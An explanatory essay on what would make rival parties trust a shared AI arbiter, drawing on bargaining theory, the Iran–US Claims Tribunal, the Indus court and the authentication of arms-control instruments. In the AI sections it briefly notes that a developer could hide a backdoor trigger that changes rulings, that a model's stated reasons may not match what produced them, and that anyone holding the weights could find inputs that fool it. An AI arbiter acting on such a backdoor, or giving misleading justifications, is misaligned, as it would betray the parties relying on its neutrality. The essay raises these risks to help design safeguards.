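# What would make two adversaries both willing to trust the same AI arbiter

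## Why an adversary would accept an arbiter, and when it would refuse

An arbiter is a third party whose ruling the parties to a dispute have agreed in advance to accept. States have used arbiters to settle borders, and companies use them to settle disputes over broken contracts, mostly because the alternatives (a war, a lawsuit, walking away from a good deal) are worse. But someone could capture the arbiter, meaning make it secretly serve some interest other than the agreed rules. This risk matters most between enemies, because a party that expects its opponent to cheat will also expect it to try to capture the arbiter. The arbiter's developer or an outsider with a stake in the result could also capture it.

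*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable AI model can act as the trusted third party between people who do not trust each other. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes neutral AI adjudicators that would settle contract disputes and, where possible, release the money themselves.

A model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. A program runs the model on huge amounts of text and many practice tasks, and after each step it adjusts the weights so that the output comes closer to what the developer wants. Whoever controls the training therefore has a great deal of control over the rulings, and the file of weights contains only numbers, with no written rules for anyone to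 read.

### Arbiters, mediators and escrow holders

The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, in the Centre for International Law's text, draws the line between arbiters and diplomatic mediators. States that go to arbitration choose their own judges and undertake to submit to the award. A mediator only tries to reconcile the two sides. Its proposals are advice, and its job ends as soon as either side turns them down. (Game theorists use "mediator" for something else, a third party to which players may hand their move and which acts by a rule published beforehand.)

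An escrow holder keeps money, goods or secrets and releases them only on agreed conditions, so it need not judge anything difficult. In the simplest version that *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes, two traders send their goods to a trusted third party, which passes them on once both have arrived. Running every exchange this way is expensive, so designers usually prefer an "optimistic" protocol, in which the traders deal directly and call in the third party only if one of them has sent its share and received nothing. This works only if the third party can force the defaulter to deliver.

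### The acceptance condition

A party's outside option is what it expects to get if it refuses the arbiter. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats war as a lottery, worth the prize times the chance of winning, minus the cost of fighting. Suppose two parties must divide $100. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each party. Neither should accept less than $30, and any split that gives each party between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

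So why does anyone fight? Fearon finds two main reasons. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to lie about it; and the sides may be unable to commit themselves to a bargain that one of them would later want to break. An arbiter could help with both, since it can hear secrets that the parties would never tell each other, and it can have a deposit behind its ruling. But it also brings in the risk of capture. As an illustration only, call the whole stake 1 and let a party accept the arbiter if

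(1 − q)p ≥ w − c

Here p is the share the party expects from an honest arbiter, q is its estimate of the chance that the other side has captured the arbiter (in which case the party gets nothing), w is the share it expects from a fight, and c is the cost of fighting. The right-hand side is the outside option. Rearranging gives the most suspicion a party can tolerate, q = 1 − (w − c)/p.

| p | w | c | Outside option (w − c) | Highest tolerable q |
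| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 (Fearon's example) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | none: refuses even at q = 0 |

The higher the cost of fighting, c, the higher the risk a sensible party will accept that the arbiter is crooked. At c = 0.1, a party refuses arbitration once it thinks that risk is more than one in five. At c = 0.25, it should accept a risk as high as one in two.

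In the last row, a party with w = 0.7 and c = 0.1 expects 0.6 from fighting and 0.5 from a perfectly honest arbiter, so no proof of honesty will persuade it to accept. It will accept only if the terms change, for instance through a side payment or a narrower question. If the new terms raised its expected share from an honest arbiter to 0.75, it would tolerate q up to 0.2. Its weaker opponent would tolerate the same q, because it would expect 0.25 from an honest arbiter and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight.

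The formula treats capture as a total loss, which overstates the danger when the captor must use its control subtly to avoid detection. It also ignores attitudes to risk.

### The compliance condition

Agreeing to an arbiter is one decision, and obeying it after losing is another. Take a loser who gets nothing by obeying. By defying the ruling and fighting it gets w − c, less whatever it forfeits. If both parties put a deposit in escrow before the ruling, the loser will obey only if its deposit is at least w − c. With w = 0.5 and c = 0.1 that is 0.4, or 40% of everything in dispute. A party with w = 0.7 would have to deposit 0.6, so the side best able to defy the ruling must put up the most. (The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had an escrow account from which it paid awards.)

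The two conditions are in tension, because a deposit that makes the loser obey an honest arbiter also makes it obey a captured one. Without a deposit, a party would risk little by agreeing to the arbiter, since it could ignore a corrupt ruling and fight. But its opponent could ignore an honest ruling just as easily, and the arbiter would settle nothing. The risk from a deposit is greater if the arbiter also controls the escrow, because a captured arbiter could then confiscate the deposit as well as award everything to the other side. With p = w = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a deposit of 0.4, the highest tolerable q drops from 0.2 to about 0.11. That is a decent argument for having someone other than the arbiter control the escrow.

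The Beagle Channel dispute between Argentina and Chile shows what happens when the compliance condition fails. In 1971 the two countries agreed to submit their dispute over the channel, at the southern tip of South America, to binding arbitration by the British Crown. A separate arbitral court of five judges from the International Court of Justice heard the case, and the 1977 award gave Chile all three contested islands. Argentina declared the award null and void in its reply of 25 January 1978, reproduced in *Declaración de Nulidad Argentina al Laudo de su Majestad Británica de 1977* (2010). According to Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, one of Argentina's grounds was that the award contained provisions on the Straits of Magellan, which the parties had never put to the court.

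Argentina was the stronger military power, and the agreement, as Laudy describes it, gave the award legal force but set no penalty for defying it. When Chile proposed taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which had not heard it before, Argentina replied unofficially that this would be a cause for war. According to one report, Argentina planned to invade the islands on 22 December 1978, but bad weather delayed the invasion by a day. On the 23rd, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy. They accepted the Vatican as a mediator with no power to bind either of them, and signed a treaty in 1984.

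An arbiter can help keep the peace without the power to enforce its decisions. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) model two disputants who each know their own strength but not the other's, and who take part only if they expect to do at least as well as by fighting. They find that a mediator who can only recommend a settlement prevents war as often as an arbitrator who can enforce one.

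The mediator can prevent fighting by sometimes concealing from a strong party that its opponent is weak. When the two sides are equally strong, it recommends an even split. When one is stronger, it sometimes recommends a lopsided split and sometimes an even one. A strong party offered half therefore cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, and has no reason to fight. The result depends on confidential meetings and on a mediator that can commit to quitting in some cases, so that weak parties gain nothing by pretending to be strong. It also assumes that the mediator is unbiased (q = 0 in the terms used above).

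### Two parties, two sets of beliefs

Each party has to pass both tests, using its own p, q, w and c. Suppose one state has built the arbiter and puts q at 0.02, while its rival puts q at 0.3. With the other numbers as in the first row of the table, the builder expects 0.49 and accepts. The rival expects 0.35 and refuses, because it can get 0.4 by fighting. More of the kind of evidence that satisfied the builder, such as tests by its own engineers, will not help unless the rival has reason to believe it.

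The parties may look for different qualities in an arbiter, and so want different evidence about it. Laudy reports that Chile, which held a favourable award, wanted a mediator that respected international law and was too powerful for Argentina to ignore. Argentina wanted a neutral mediator, by which it meant one willing to set the award aside and start afresh. The Vatican satisfied both countries.

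Members of the public are similarly divided over AI. In the survey behind *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), one respondent praised the "incorruptibility" that AI would bring to the legal system, while another thought AI "easily manipulated". The respondents had no dispute at stake, so their answers can't provide a value for q, but the survey does suggest that two people can begin with very different views of the same technology.

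Optimism about winning can also rule out a bargain. If both sides in Fearon's example felt sure of winning, each would demand at least $80 of the $100. Overconfidence about the arbiter, however, makes both sides more willing to sign. When each is convinced that the rules favour it, both expect a high p and agree readily. One of them then loses unexpectedly, and its compliance depends on the deposit. Eagerness to sign can also be a bad sign, since a party that had secretly captured the arbiter would be the most eager.

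### What changes when the arbiter is an AI

At least in principle, each side can test its own copy of an AI arbiter on thousands of invented disputes of its choosing, then erase the model's memory of them, which is impossible with a human judge. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier used on 31 US federal judges, varying only how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not.

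Rerunning the same case can also show whether a model's verdict is stable. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled 500 questions from real two-party cases and asked leading models of the time each question repeatedly, with the randomness setting at zero. The models sometimes named different winners for the same question. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the study is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method. Human judges probably waver on hard cases too, but no one can test this by having a judge decide the same case afresh many times.

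Faults are easier to fix, too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that reversing one biased official's decision on appeal does little for the rest of the system, whereas a correction to a central AI system can improve every later case. (The reverse also holds: a hidden bias in that system would affect every case.)

Adversaries have secrets, so it matters whether an arbiter can erase what it learns. A human arbiter can promise to keep a secret but can't choose to forget it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes AI agents in sealed hardware that examine confidential information and then delete it beyond recovery. A seller could then show an invention to a buyer's agent without giving it away if the deal fell through.

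However, an AI arbiter has a developer, which is another party to account for. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes a design for checking AI evaluations of grant proposals, has to treat the applicant, the agency, the model provider and the appeals board separately. A dispute adds a second party with opposed interests. Human arbiters have governments and employers, but no one trained them from scratch. A developer could build in a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour when a particular phrase or pattern appears, and thousands of ordinary test cases might never set it off. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model for known backdoors before the parties rely on it.

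The reasons behind a ruling are also hard to discern. A model can write a fluent justification, but the justification is itself model output and may not describe what produced the decision. A human judge's opinion can mislead too, but people have long practice at guessing other people's motives. Forethought concedes that the full version of its arbitration scheme would need a level of neutrality that "isn't attainable today", and expects that people will want a lot of confidence in an AI arbiter before they let it bind them on anything important.

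### Five requirements

Five requirements could provide that confidence. Most of them affect q, but none changes w or c, so they would not persuade a party that would rather fight than face an honest arbiter.

- A neutrality audit tests whether rulings change when only the identity of the parties changes. It lowers q, and it also gives each side a better estimate of p.
- Joint development means that both parties choose or build the model together, along with the rules it applies. It lowers q for both at once and lets them negotiate over p. The 1907 convention has a human counterpart: each side appoints two arbitrators, only one of whom may be its own national or nominee, and if every attempt to agree on an umpire fails, the parties draw lots.
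- Inspectable weights let each side's experts search the model for hidden loyalties, which lowers q if the search is any good. There is a price, because, as Shumailov and colleagues warn, anyone who has the weights can work out in private which inputs fool the model.
- Tamper evidence means that any alteration leaves a trace that the parties can detect. It stops q from climbing again after the tests, by showing that the model giving the ruling is the one they examined.
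- A dispute procedure settles how a loser can challenge a ruling, who decides whether the arbiter has strayed beyond its question (Argentina's complaint about the Straits), and when the escrow holder pays out. It sets the deposit in the compliance condition. It also softens the loss behind q: if appeals replaced half of all crooked rulings with honest ones, the party in the first row of the table could tolerate a q of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

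## The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and its escrow account

In January 1981 Iran and the United States agreed to let one tribunal settle thousands of claims between them, even though they had no diplomatic relations and Iran was still holding 52 Americans hostage. The tribunal still sits in The Hague, and Iran reportedly filed a new case there in 2026, while the two countries were at war.

The Shah of Iran fled the revolution in January 1979 and arrived in New York for medical treatment that October, according to Lagergren, the tribunal's first president. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets. American companies that had lost property or contracts in the revolution sued Iran in US courts, where judges attached Iranian assets, blocking them as security for the claims. Algeria mediated by carrying messages between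 the two governments, and on 19 January 1981 it recorded their promises in two documents, the Algiers Declarations.

### The Algiers bargain

The escrow account meant that neither the United States nor Iran had to act first and hope that the other would follow. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) required the United States to move Iranian gold, cash and securities worth $7.955 billion into escrow in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran then had to free the hostages, and the bank would release the assets once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Before that certification, either state could cancel the deal on 72 hours' notice, and if the hostages had not left, everything in escrow would go back to the United States.

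Iran received only about $2.87 billion of this money straight away. About $3.667 billion went to repay loans from groups of banks, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow against other bank debts.

The companies' claims would take longer to resolve. The United States agreed to end the lawsuits in its courts, cancel the attachments and send the claims to binding arbitration. The American claimants could no longer sue at home, so they lost their alternative to arbitration. Iran had no good alternative either, because without a deal its assets would have stayed frozen and subject to American court orders.

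The two states also excluded some of the most contentious questions from arbitration. No one could bring a claim over the hostage-taking, and the tribunal could not hear disputes under contracts that reserved them for Iranian courts, an exclusion that reflected the position of Iran's parliament. I would guess that including either question could have made the agreement fail, however honest the arbiter.

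### How the nine members get their seats

Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members. Those six choose the other three by agreement, and pick one of the three as president. Most claims go to a chamber of three, made up of one member appointed by each government and a neutral chair. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, cases go to chambers by lot, which makes it hard for anyone to steer a claim towards a friendly chair.

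If government appointees always voted for their own side, the neutral would decide every case in a chamber. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the other side has captured any given neutral. A party then runs a 10% risk in a chamber. In the full tribunal of nine a majority is five votes, so a captor with its own three appointees still needs two of the three neutrals. If the captures are independent, the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. (Three copies of one AI model would not give the same protection, because a backdoor in one copy would be in all of them.)

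Government appointees serve as witnesses even if their votes cancel out. Under the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (1983), the members deliberate in secret, and normally only they and the tribunal's secretary-general may attend. A government can therefore learn that something has gone wrong in the deliberations only through its appointees, and any member may record a dissent. For an AI arbiter, the nearest equivalent is probably letting each side's engineers inspect the weights.

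Under the tribunal's rules, a party can delay the appointment of a neutral but can't block it. If the six can't agree on a neutral within thirty days, either government can ask an outside appointing authority to choose. If the governments haven't agreed on an appointing authority, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, designates one. The tribunal needed this procedure in 1984, when Lagergren resigned. President Reagan's report to Congress that October (Reagan Library, 1984) describes several rounds of failed talks among the six. The United States then turned to the appointing authority, Judge Moons of the Dutch Supreme Court, who named a West German law professor, Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel.

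### Striking names from a list

The appointing authority normally sends both parties the same list of at least three names. Each party has fifteen days to delete the names it objects to and number the rest in order of preference. The authority then appoints someone neither party deleted, following their preferences as far as it can. The tribunal's rules do not limit deletions, so the parties can between them delete every name. If that happens, the authority chooses at its own discretion.

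Other versions limit the deletions so that at least one name always survives. For example, with five candidates, A to E, each party strikes two and ranks the other three, and the surviving name with the lowest combined rank wins. Suppose Party X prefers them in the order A, B, C, D, E, and Party Y in the order C, B, A, D, E, so both think D and E are the worst.

| X strikes | Y strikes | Names left | Result |
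| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, E | D, E | A, B, C | Tie (4 points each), settled by lot |
| B, C | D, E | A | A, the first choice of X |
| D, E | A, B | C | C, the first choice of Y |
| B, C | A, B | D, E | D, the fourth choice of both |

If both parties honestly strike the names they like least, they get one of the three candidates both find tolerable. But if X guesses that Y will strike D and E, X can use its own strikes on B and C to make sure of A. If both parties try this, they end up with D, whom neither wanted.

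Economists call this kind of procedure veto-rank, and it is common. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) analysed its problems and proposed an alternative called shortlisting, in which the parties move in turn. With five candidates, one party picks three and the other chooses one of those three.

Y always gets one of its top three choices, because any three of the five names must include at least one of them. X can get whichever of Y's top three it likes best by listing that name with two that Y likes less. X's top three and Y's top three must overlap, so X gets its third choice or better. There is also no candidate whom both would prefer to the winner, because that person would be among Y's top three and X would have chosen them instead. In the example, X lists A, D and E, and Y takes A.

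The party that writes the list has an advantage (if Y had written it, the result would have been C), so a coin toss would be a fair way to decide who does. The party writing the list also needs a good idea of what the other side likes. When de Clippel and colleagues tested both procedures on people, the results agreed with the theory. Veto-rank had the predicted disadvantages, and shortlisting did better.

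Two parties could choose an AI arbiter from five candidate models in the same way, and each could test all five before the list was circulated. But no method of choosing from the list would help if someone had gained control of every model on it.

### Challenges and empty chairs

A government that doubts a member's impartiality has fifteen days to send a written challenge, counting from the appointment or from the day it learned of the problem. If the other government agrees or the member steps down, he is replaced. Otherwise the appointing authority decides. A company with a claim can challenge a member only over that claim, and only the two governments can object to him in general. A replacement is chosen the same way as the member who left, so a government that loses an appointee names the next one.

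Several rules allow a case to continue when a party or an arbitrator doesn't take part. If the respondent files no defence, the case continues. If a party misses a hearing without good reason, the tribunal may proceed without it, and if a party won't produce documents, the tribunal may rule on the evidence it has. Two of a chamber's three members can make an award, but if the third doesn't sign, the award must include the reason.

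A member who resigns must still finish every case in which he has already sat through a hearing on the merits. Otherwise a government that expected to lose could have its appointee resign just before the ruling.

### The security account

In most arbitrations, the winner has to collect the award from the loser. The Algiers Declarations dealt with this in advance by creating a security account, a second escrow used only to pay awards against Iran.

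The money came from Iranian deposits in American banks. As the banks released the deposits, half went to Iran and half to the escrow account, until the account held $1 billion. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level. Any money left over would go back to Iran only after the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award.

Algeria's central bank was the escrow agent. In August 1981 it signed a technical agreement with Iran's central bank, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, according to case papers published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2021). The Settlement Bank held the account in the Algerian central bank's name. According to the Dutch treaty text on Overheid.nl, the account's "sole purpose" was to hold money for the tribunal's awards and pay them.

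When the tribunal made an award against Iran, the tribunal's president notified the Algerian central bank, which told the Dutch bank to pay. The money went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, acting for the US government, and from there to the claimant. As long as the account held enough money, Iran didn't have to approve the payment or do anything to comply. This differs from the previous section's compliance condition, in which a loser obeys because it would otherwise forfeit a deposit.

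The escrow account could pay out without Iran's consent, but it relied on Iran to replenish it. Iran stopped doing so in November 1992, and the balance later fell below $500 million. The United States complained to the tribunal, which held in December 2000 that Iran was in breach of its duty. In September 2003 the two sides were back before the tribunal in another case over the same shortfall (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 2020). The account did receive some money after 1992, because Iran agreed in February 1996 that part of a settlement payment from the United States could go into it.

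The account also secured only awards against Iran. Iran may seek to enforce awards against the United States in the courts of any country, but it has no fund to draw on.

### The assault on Judge Mangård

The harshest criticism of the account came from inside the tribunal. Shafei Shafeiei, one of the three Iranian members, spent July 1983 on leave that he said he had announced beforehand. The other two members of his chamber, Pierre Bellet of France and George Aldrich of the United States, issued four awards without him and recorded his name at the end. One of the awards was for $500,000 to an American architecture firm.

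Shafeiei (1983), in *Reason for Absence of Signature of Mr. Shafie Shafeiei*, called the awards illegal and blamed the security account for them. He argued that winners normally want a tribunal to follow its own rules, because courts may refuse to enforce an irregular award. Because the account paid automatically, he said, neither the American claimants nor the judges had to worry about this.

The argument is good, even though it came from a furious man telling one side of the story. Easy payment enforces a captured arbiter's rulings, and it could also make an honest arbiter careless. Shafeiei's vote could not have changed the results if Bellet and Aldrich agreed, but Iran lost the chance for him to persuade Bellet, and its only witness to the deliberations.

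Iran had earlier objected to another neutral arbitrator, Nils Mangård of Sweden. The tribunal's case report *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982) records that in January 1982 Iran alleged he lacked neutrality and claimed the right to disqualify him unilaterally. Mangård kept his seat. A party with that right could remove any neutral arbitrator who voted against it, and the tribunal would soon have none left.

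On 3 September 1984 Shafeiei and another Iranian member, Mahmoud Kashani, physically attacked Mangård to keep him out of the tribunal. Proceedings stopped two days later, with no date set for them to resume. Lagergren's resignation was about to take effect, so the tribunal also risked losing its president.

The United States filed a formal challenge against both attackers, to take effect if Iran did not remove them. Meanwhile, a special chamber continued to handle withdrawals and settlements that the parties had already agreed on. Moons had named Böckstiegel two days before the attack, and Lagergren made him acting president. Iran replaced both attackers before Moons had ruled on the challenge, and hearings resumed.

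The rules helped, since they gave the United States an alternative to walking out. But they could not have made Iran send two new members in good faith. I think Iran's financial stake explains more. Iran had large claims of its own before the tribunal, and it could recover what was left in the security account only through the tribunal's president. By walking out, Iran would have abandoned both, while the Americans could have gone on collecting.

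Iran has since used the official procedure, which requires challenges to go to the appointing authority. It has challenged a later president, another neutral member and an American member this way, and a volume of *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports* edited by Caplan reproduces the notices.

### Claims, payments and the position in late 2026

Private claimants had until 19 January 1982 to file. About 1,000 claims were for $250,000 or more, and about 2,800 were for less. By the end of September 1984, the security account had paid Americans just over $306 million. By then the tribunal had made 151 final decisions, 111 of them awards to American claimants.

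The count is less lopsided than it looks, because 76 of the 111 awards to Americans only recorded settlements that the parties had negotiated. Americans had won 35 contested cases, while the tribunal had dismissed 32 claims, 19 for lack of jurisdiction and 13 on the merits. Three awards went to the Iranian government and one to the US government. These figures don't prove that the tribunal was neutral, since no one knows how many of the claims deserved to win. No one could have audited the judges for neutrality either.

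The two states settled most of the small claims in May 1990 by agreeing on a lump sum, which the United States then divided among its own claimants. The Justice Department's *Completed Programs* lists 3,066 claims, of which 1,066 succeeded, for about $41.6 million in principal. The winners received all of their principal and about 35% of the interest. Across all private claims, by the US State Department's count, the tribunal has ordered Iran to pay Americans more than $2.5 billion. That is well over twice what the security account held at the start, so Iran's duty to refill it mattered in practice.

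The tribunal has completed more than 3,900 cases, according to *The Latest Award from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal* (Schwebel and Teitelbaum, 2017). All the private claims are finished. The remaining cases are a few very large disputes between the two governments, mostly over military equipment the Shah bought. *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (Smyth, 2026) reports that the tribunal heard the largest of these in 2019 and was still deliberating in February 2026.

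Iran's claims, which have no fund behind them, have been harder to collect. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some Iranian property, including a Stradivarius violin. Smyth could not establish how far the United States had complied. Iran did better by negotiating. In 2016 the United States settled part of a claim over a trust account for arms purchases. It returned $400 million in cash and, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), added $1.3 billion in interest.

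On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large military campaign against Iran. Iran's reported new case, A-34, concerns American military operations since early 2025. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, the case relies on the United States' pledge in the Algiers Declarations not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. The 1982 deadline for filing claims doesn't apply to disputes about the declarations themselves.

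In a similar case from 1996, the United States argued that the pledge was a political statement with no legal force. The tribunal still has not decided that case, and it takes state claims in order, so it is unlikely to reach A-34 soon. Even if Iran wins, it might not collect any money. Aceris Law's *Could Iran Bring the U.S. to Arbitration Over Its Iran Strikes?* (2026) points out that a third country's courts would have to risk a quarrel with Washington to enforce the award. On 23 November 2026, CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026) reported a demand for US$290 billion, nearly 300 times the security account's opening balance.

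### India and the Indus court

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped India and Pakistan negotiate, has equally careful rules for an arbiter but no security account. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in three western ones, where India may build hydroelectric plants within design limits. Serious disputes can go to a seven-member Court of Arbitration. Each state appoints two members, and the other three are neutral umpires. If the states can't agree on an umpire, they draw lots to decide which outsider will choose one. For the engineer's seat, the draw is between the heads of MIT and Imperial College London.

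In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to rule on two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. India instead wanted a neutral expert, who handles technical questions under the treaty. The World Bank hesitated for years, then appointed both an expert and the court's chairman in 2022. India worked with the expert but boycotted the court and left its two seats empty.

India's boycott could not stop the court, because the treaty requires only the three umpires and any two of the states' appointees to be present, and Pakistan had sent two. In July 2023 the five members ruled unanimously that they had jurisdiction. India declared the treaty "in abeyance" in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The court ruled in June that this did not end its jurisdiction, and in August it issued an award on how India may design its plants. The court has continued without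 India, which maintains that it has no legal existence and has rejected its rulings.

In both disputes, the procedure worked as its drafters intended. An unwilling party could not keep a vacancy open forever or stop a ruling by refusing to take part. A boycott also disadvantages the party that boycotts, as India has no appointee to argue with the umpires or report back.

But India is upstream and controls the dams, and it has deposited no money that the Indus court could pay out. If Iran had left the tribunal in 1984, American claimants could have kept collecting from the escrow account until it was empty. Pakistan can use its awards in diplomacy, and perhaps with lenders who might finance Indian dams, but it still needs India to change how it builds and runs them.

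An AI arbiter would avoid some of these problems, since it needs no quorum and can't resign or attack another judge. But collecting on its rulings would be no easier unless the parties had already placed what they were fighting over, or something of similar value, with a third party. That is feasible for a debt but much harder for a river or a weapons programme.

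## Monitoring instruments that both host and inspector had to trust

No state will put its nuclear arsenal in escrow, so arms-control treaties rely on inspection. One state, the inspector, examines a site or weapon belonging to another, the host, and each assumes that the other would rig the instruments if it could. By the late 1980s engineers had solved this problem for a seismometer, whose readings both sides may see. They have had much less success with devices that examine warheads, because those readings are secret.

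### A seismic station on the rival's soil

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a country that suspects its rival of testing bombs would like seismometers on the rival's territory. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent almost twenty years working out how both sides could trust the data from unattended seismic stations. Gustavus Simmons described the result in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988).

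Simmons assumed that the sensors worked and dealt only with what might happen to the data afterwards. A host that had just tested a bomb could intercept the station's signal and replace it with a recording that showed no explosion.

If the station encrypted all its readings with a secret key, the host could not forge them, because without the key it could not make up a message that decrypted into sensible readings. But the host would then have a sealed foreign box on its soil, sending out messages the host could not read. As Omura (1990) points out in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, the host might suspect the box of spying.

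The inspector needs to know that nobody has changed the seismic readings, but doesn't need to keep them secret from the host. The station can therefore send its readings unencrypted, followed by an authentication code, a string of digits calculated from the readings and a secret key. If the host alters a reading, the code no longer matches, and without the key the host can only guess the correct new code. With a 20-digit code, each guess has a one in a hundred billion billion chance of being right.

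The host can now read everything except the code, but it still can't be sure that those digits are a code and not a short report from a spy. The inspector could hand over each key after it was retired so the host could check the old codes, but by then any stolen secrets would have left the country.

Public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, lets the host check the readings straight away. The station signs its readings with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but in practice no one can work out the secret key from the public one. In the version Omura describes, a tamper-proof module inside the station signs each block of readings, so the host can check signatures but can't forge them. Each signed block then goes to both countries and perhaps to the United Nations.

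Simmons had also found that some kinds of digital signature can carry a short hidden message and still pass every check. The host therefore needs a say in how the station makes its signatures, as well as the means to check them.

### Convincing a third party

Suppose the station records an explosion and the inspector takes the record to the United Nations. The host replies that the inspector forged it, which is possible because whoever built the signing module may have kept a copy of the key. But the host could say the same about a genuine record, and an outsider could not tell whether the claim was true.

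Simmons solved this by chaining together two or more signing units, with each participant supplying its own. A record counts only if every signature on it is valid.

| What the station sends | Can the host read the data? | Who could forge a record alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain readings | Yes | Either side |
| Encrypted readings | No | The inspector |
| Plain readings with a secret-key code | Yes, but it can't check the code | The inspector |
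| Plain readings with a signature from the inspector's unit | Yes, and it can check the signature | The inspector |
| Plain readings with signatures from both sides' units | Yes, and it can check both | Neither side |

With only two units, the host could still give an outsider reason to doubt the records by publishing its own key, because the inspector could then forge both signatures. A third unit supplied by the outsider would prevent this, since forging a record would also require the outsider's key. In Simmons's full scheme, each participant needs to trust only the unit it contributed, and none can weaken the others' confidence by acting alone.

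The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its worldwide network of monitoring stations is running. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia National Laboratories report, recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many members, and the network uses them. A later Sandia report, *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), describes the safeguards. The equipment sits behind a lock, and a switch reports any intrusion. The treaty's data centre and the national centres all check the signatures, and the data centre ignores data with failed signatures when it looks for explosions.

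A host can still silence a station, but other countries will notice. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. This helps when the host fools the sensor instead of altering the data, a problem Simmons set aside.

Signing also works when the host insists on seeing the data first. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a "Red Box" that signs data from monitoring equipment in a warhead facility and sends them to the host, which reviews them before forwarding them to the inspector. The host can withhold data, but any change it makes will invalidate the signature.

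### Reading a warhead without seeing the data

If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would want to confirm that a sealed container held a real one. Plutonium and other radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can recognise them from outside. But a full measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others get the bomb. The host therefore can't let the inspector read the data, although it could if the instrument were a seismometer.

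Engineers have tried to get around this with an information barrier, a detector and computer that examine the container and show only whether it has passed. Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s saw only a green light. According to Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), one inspector said the light proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton engineer, agrees the display meant nothing. A host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can produce a green light whenever it likes.

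Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines the two kinds of assurance that such a device needs. Authentication is for the inspector, who checks that the device works as specified and that nobody has altered it to falsify the results. Certification is for the host, who checks that the device doesn't reveal any secrets. (Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015) notes that arms controllers also speak of authenticating data, which is what Simmons's signatures do.)

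A device can leak secrets in unexpected ways. For example, if it stops once it has counted enough gamma rays, it will finish sooner with a stronger source, so an inspector who times it could learn something about the warhead.

### The barrier that Britain and Norway built together

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, began designing an information barrier together. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the device and its first field test. An electronic unit records the energies of the gamma rays that reach a germanium detector and checks whether they match the material the host has declared. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is missing or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the readings.

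Because the inspector would see only a coloured light, the partners thought it essential that both sides design the device. They used ordinary commercial components in separate modules. Before an inspection, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, the inspector could still check every module except the one that had processed the data.

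In 2009 each country's engineers built a prototype to the same design, so each country could compare its own device with the other's.

The field test took place in Norway that June, and the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state that was dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state that sent inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so it held no real weapon secrets to leak. The hosts took it apart over several days. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and each time it confirmed that the material was there.

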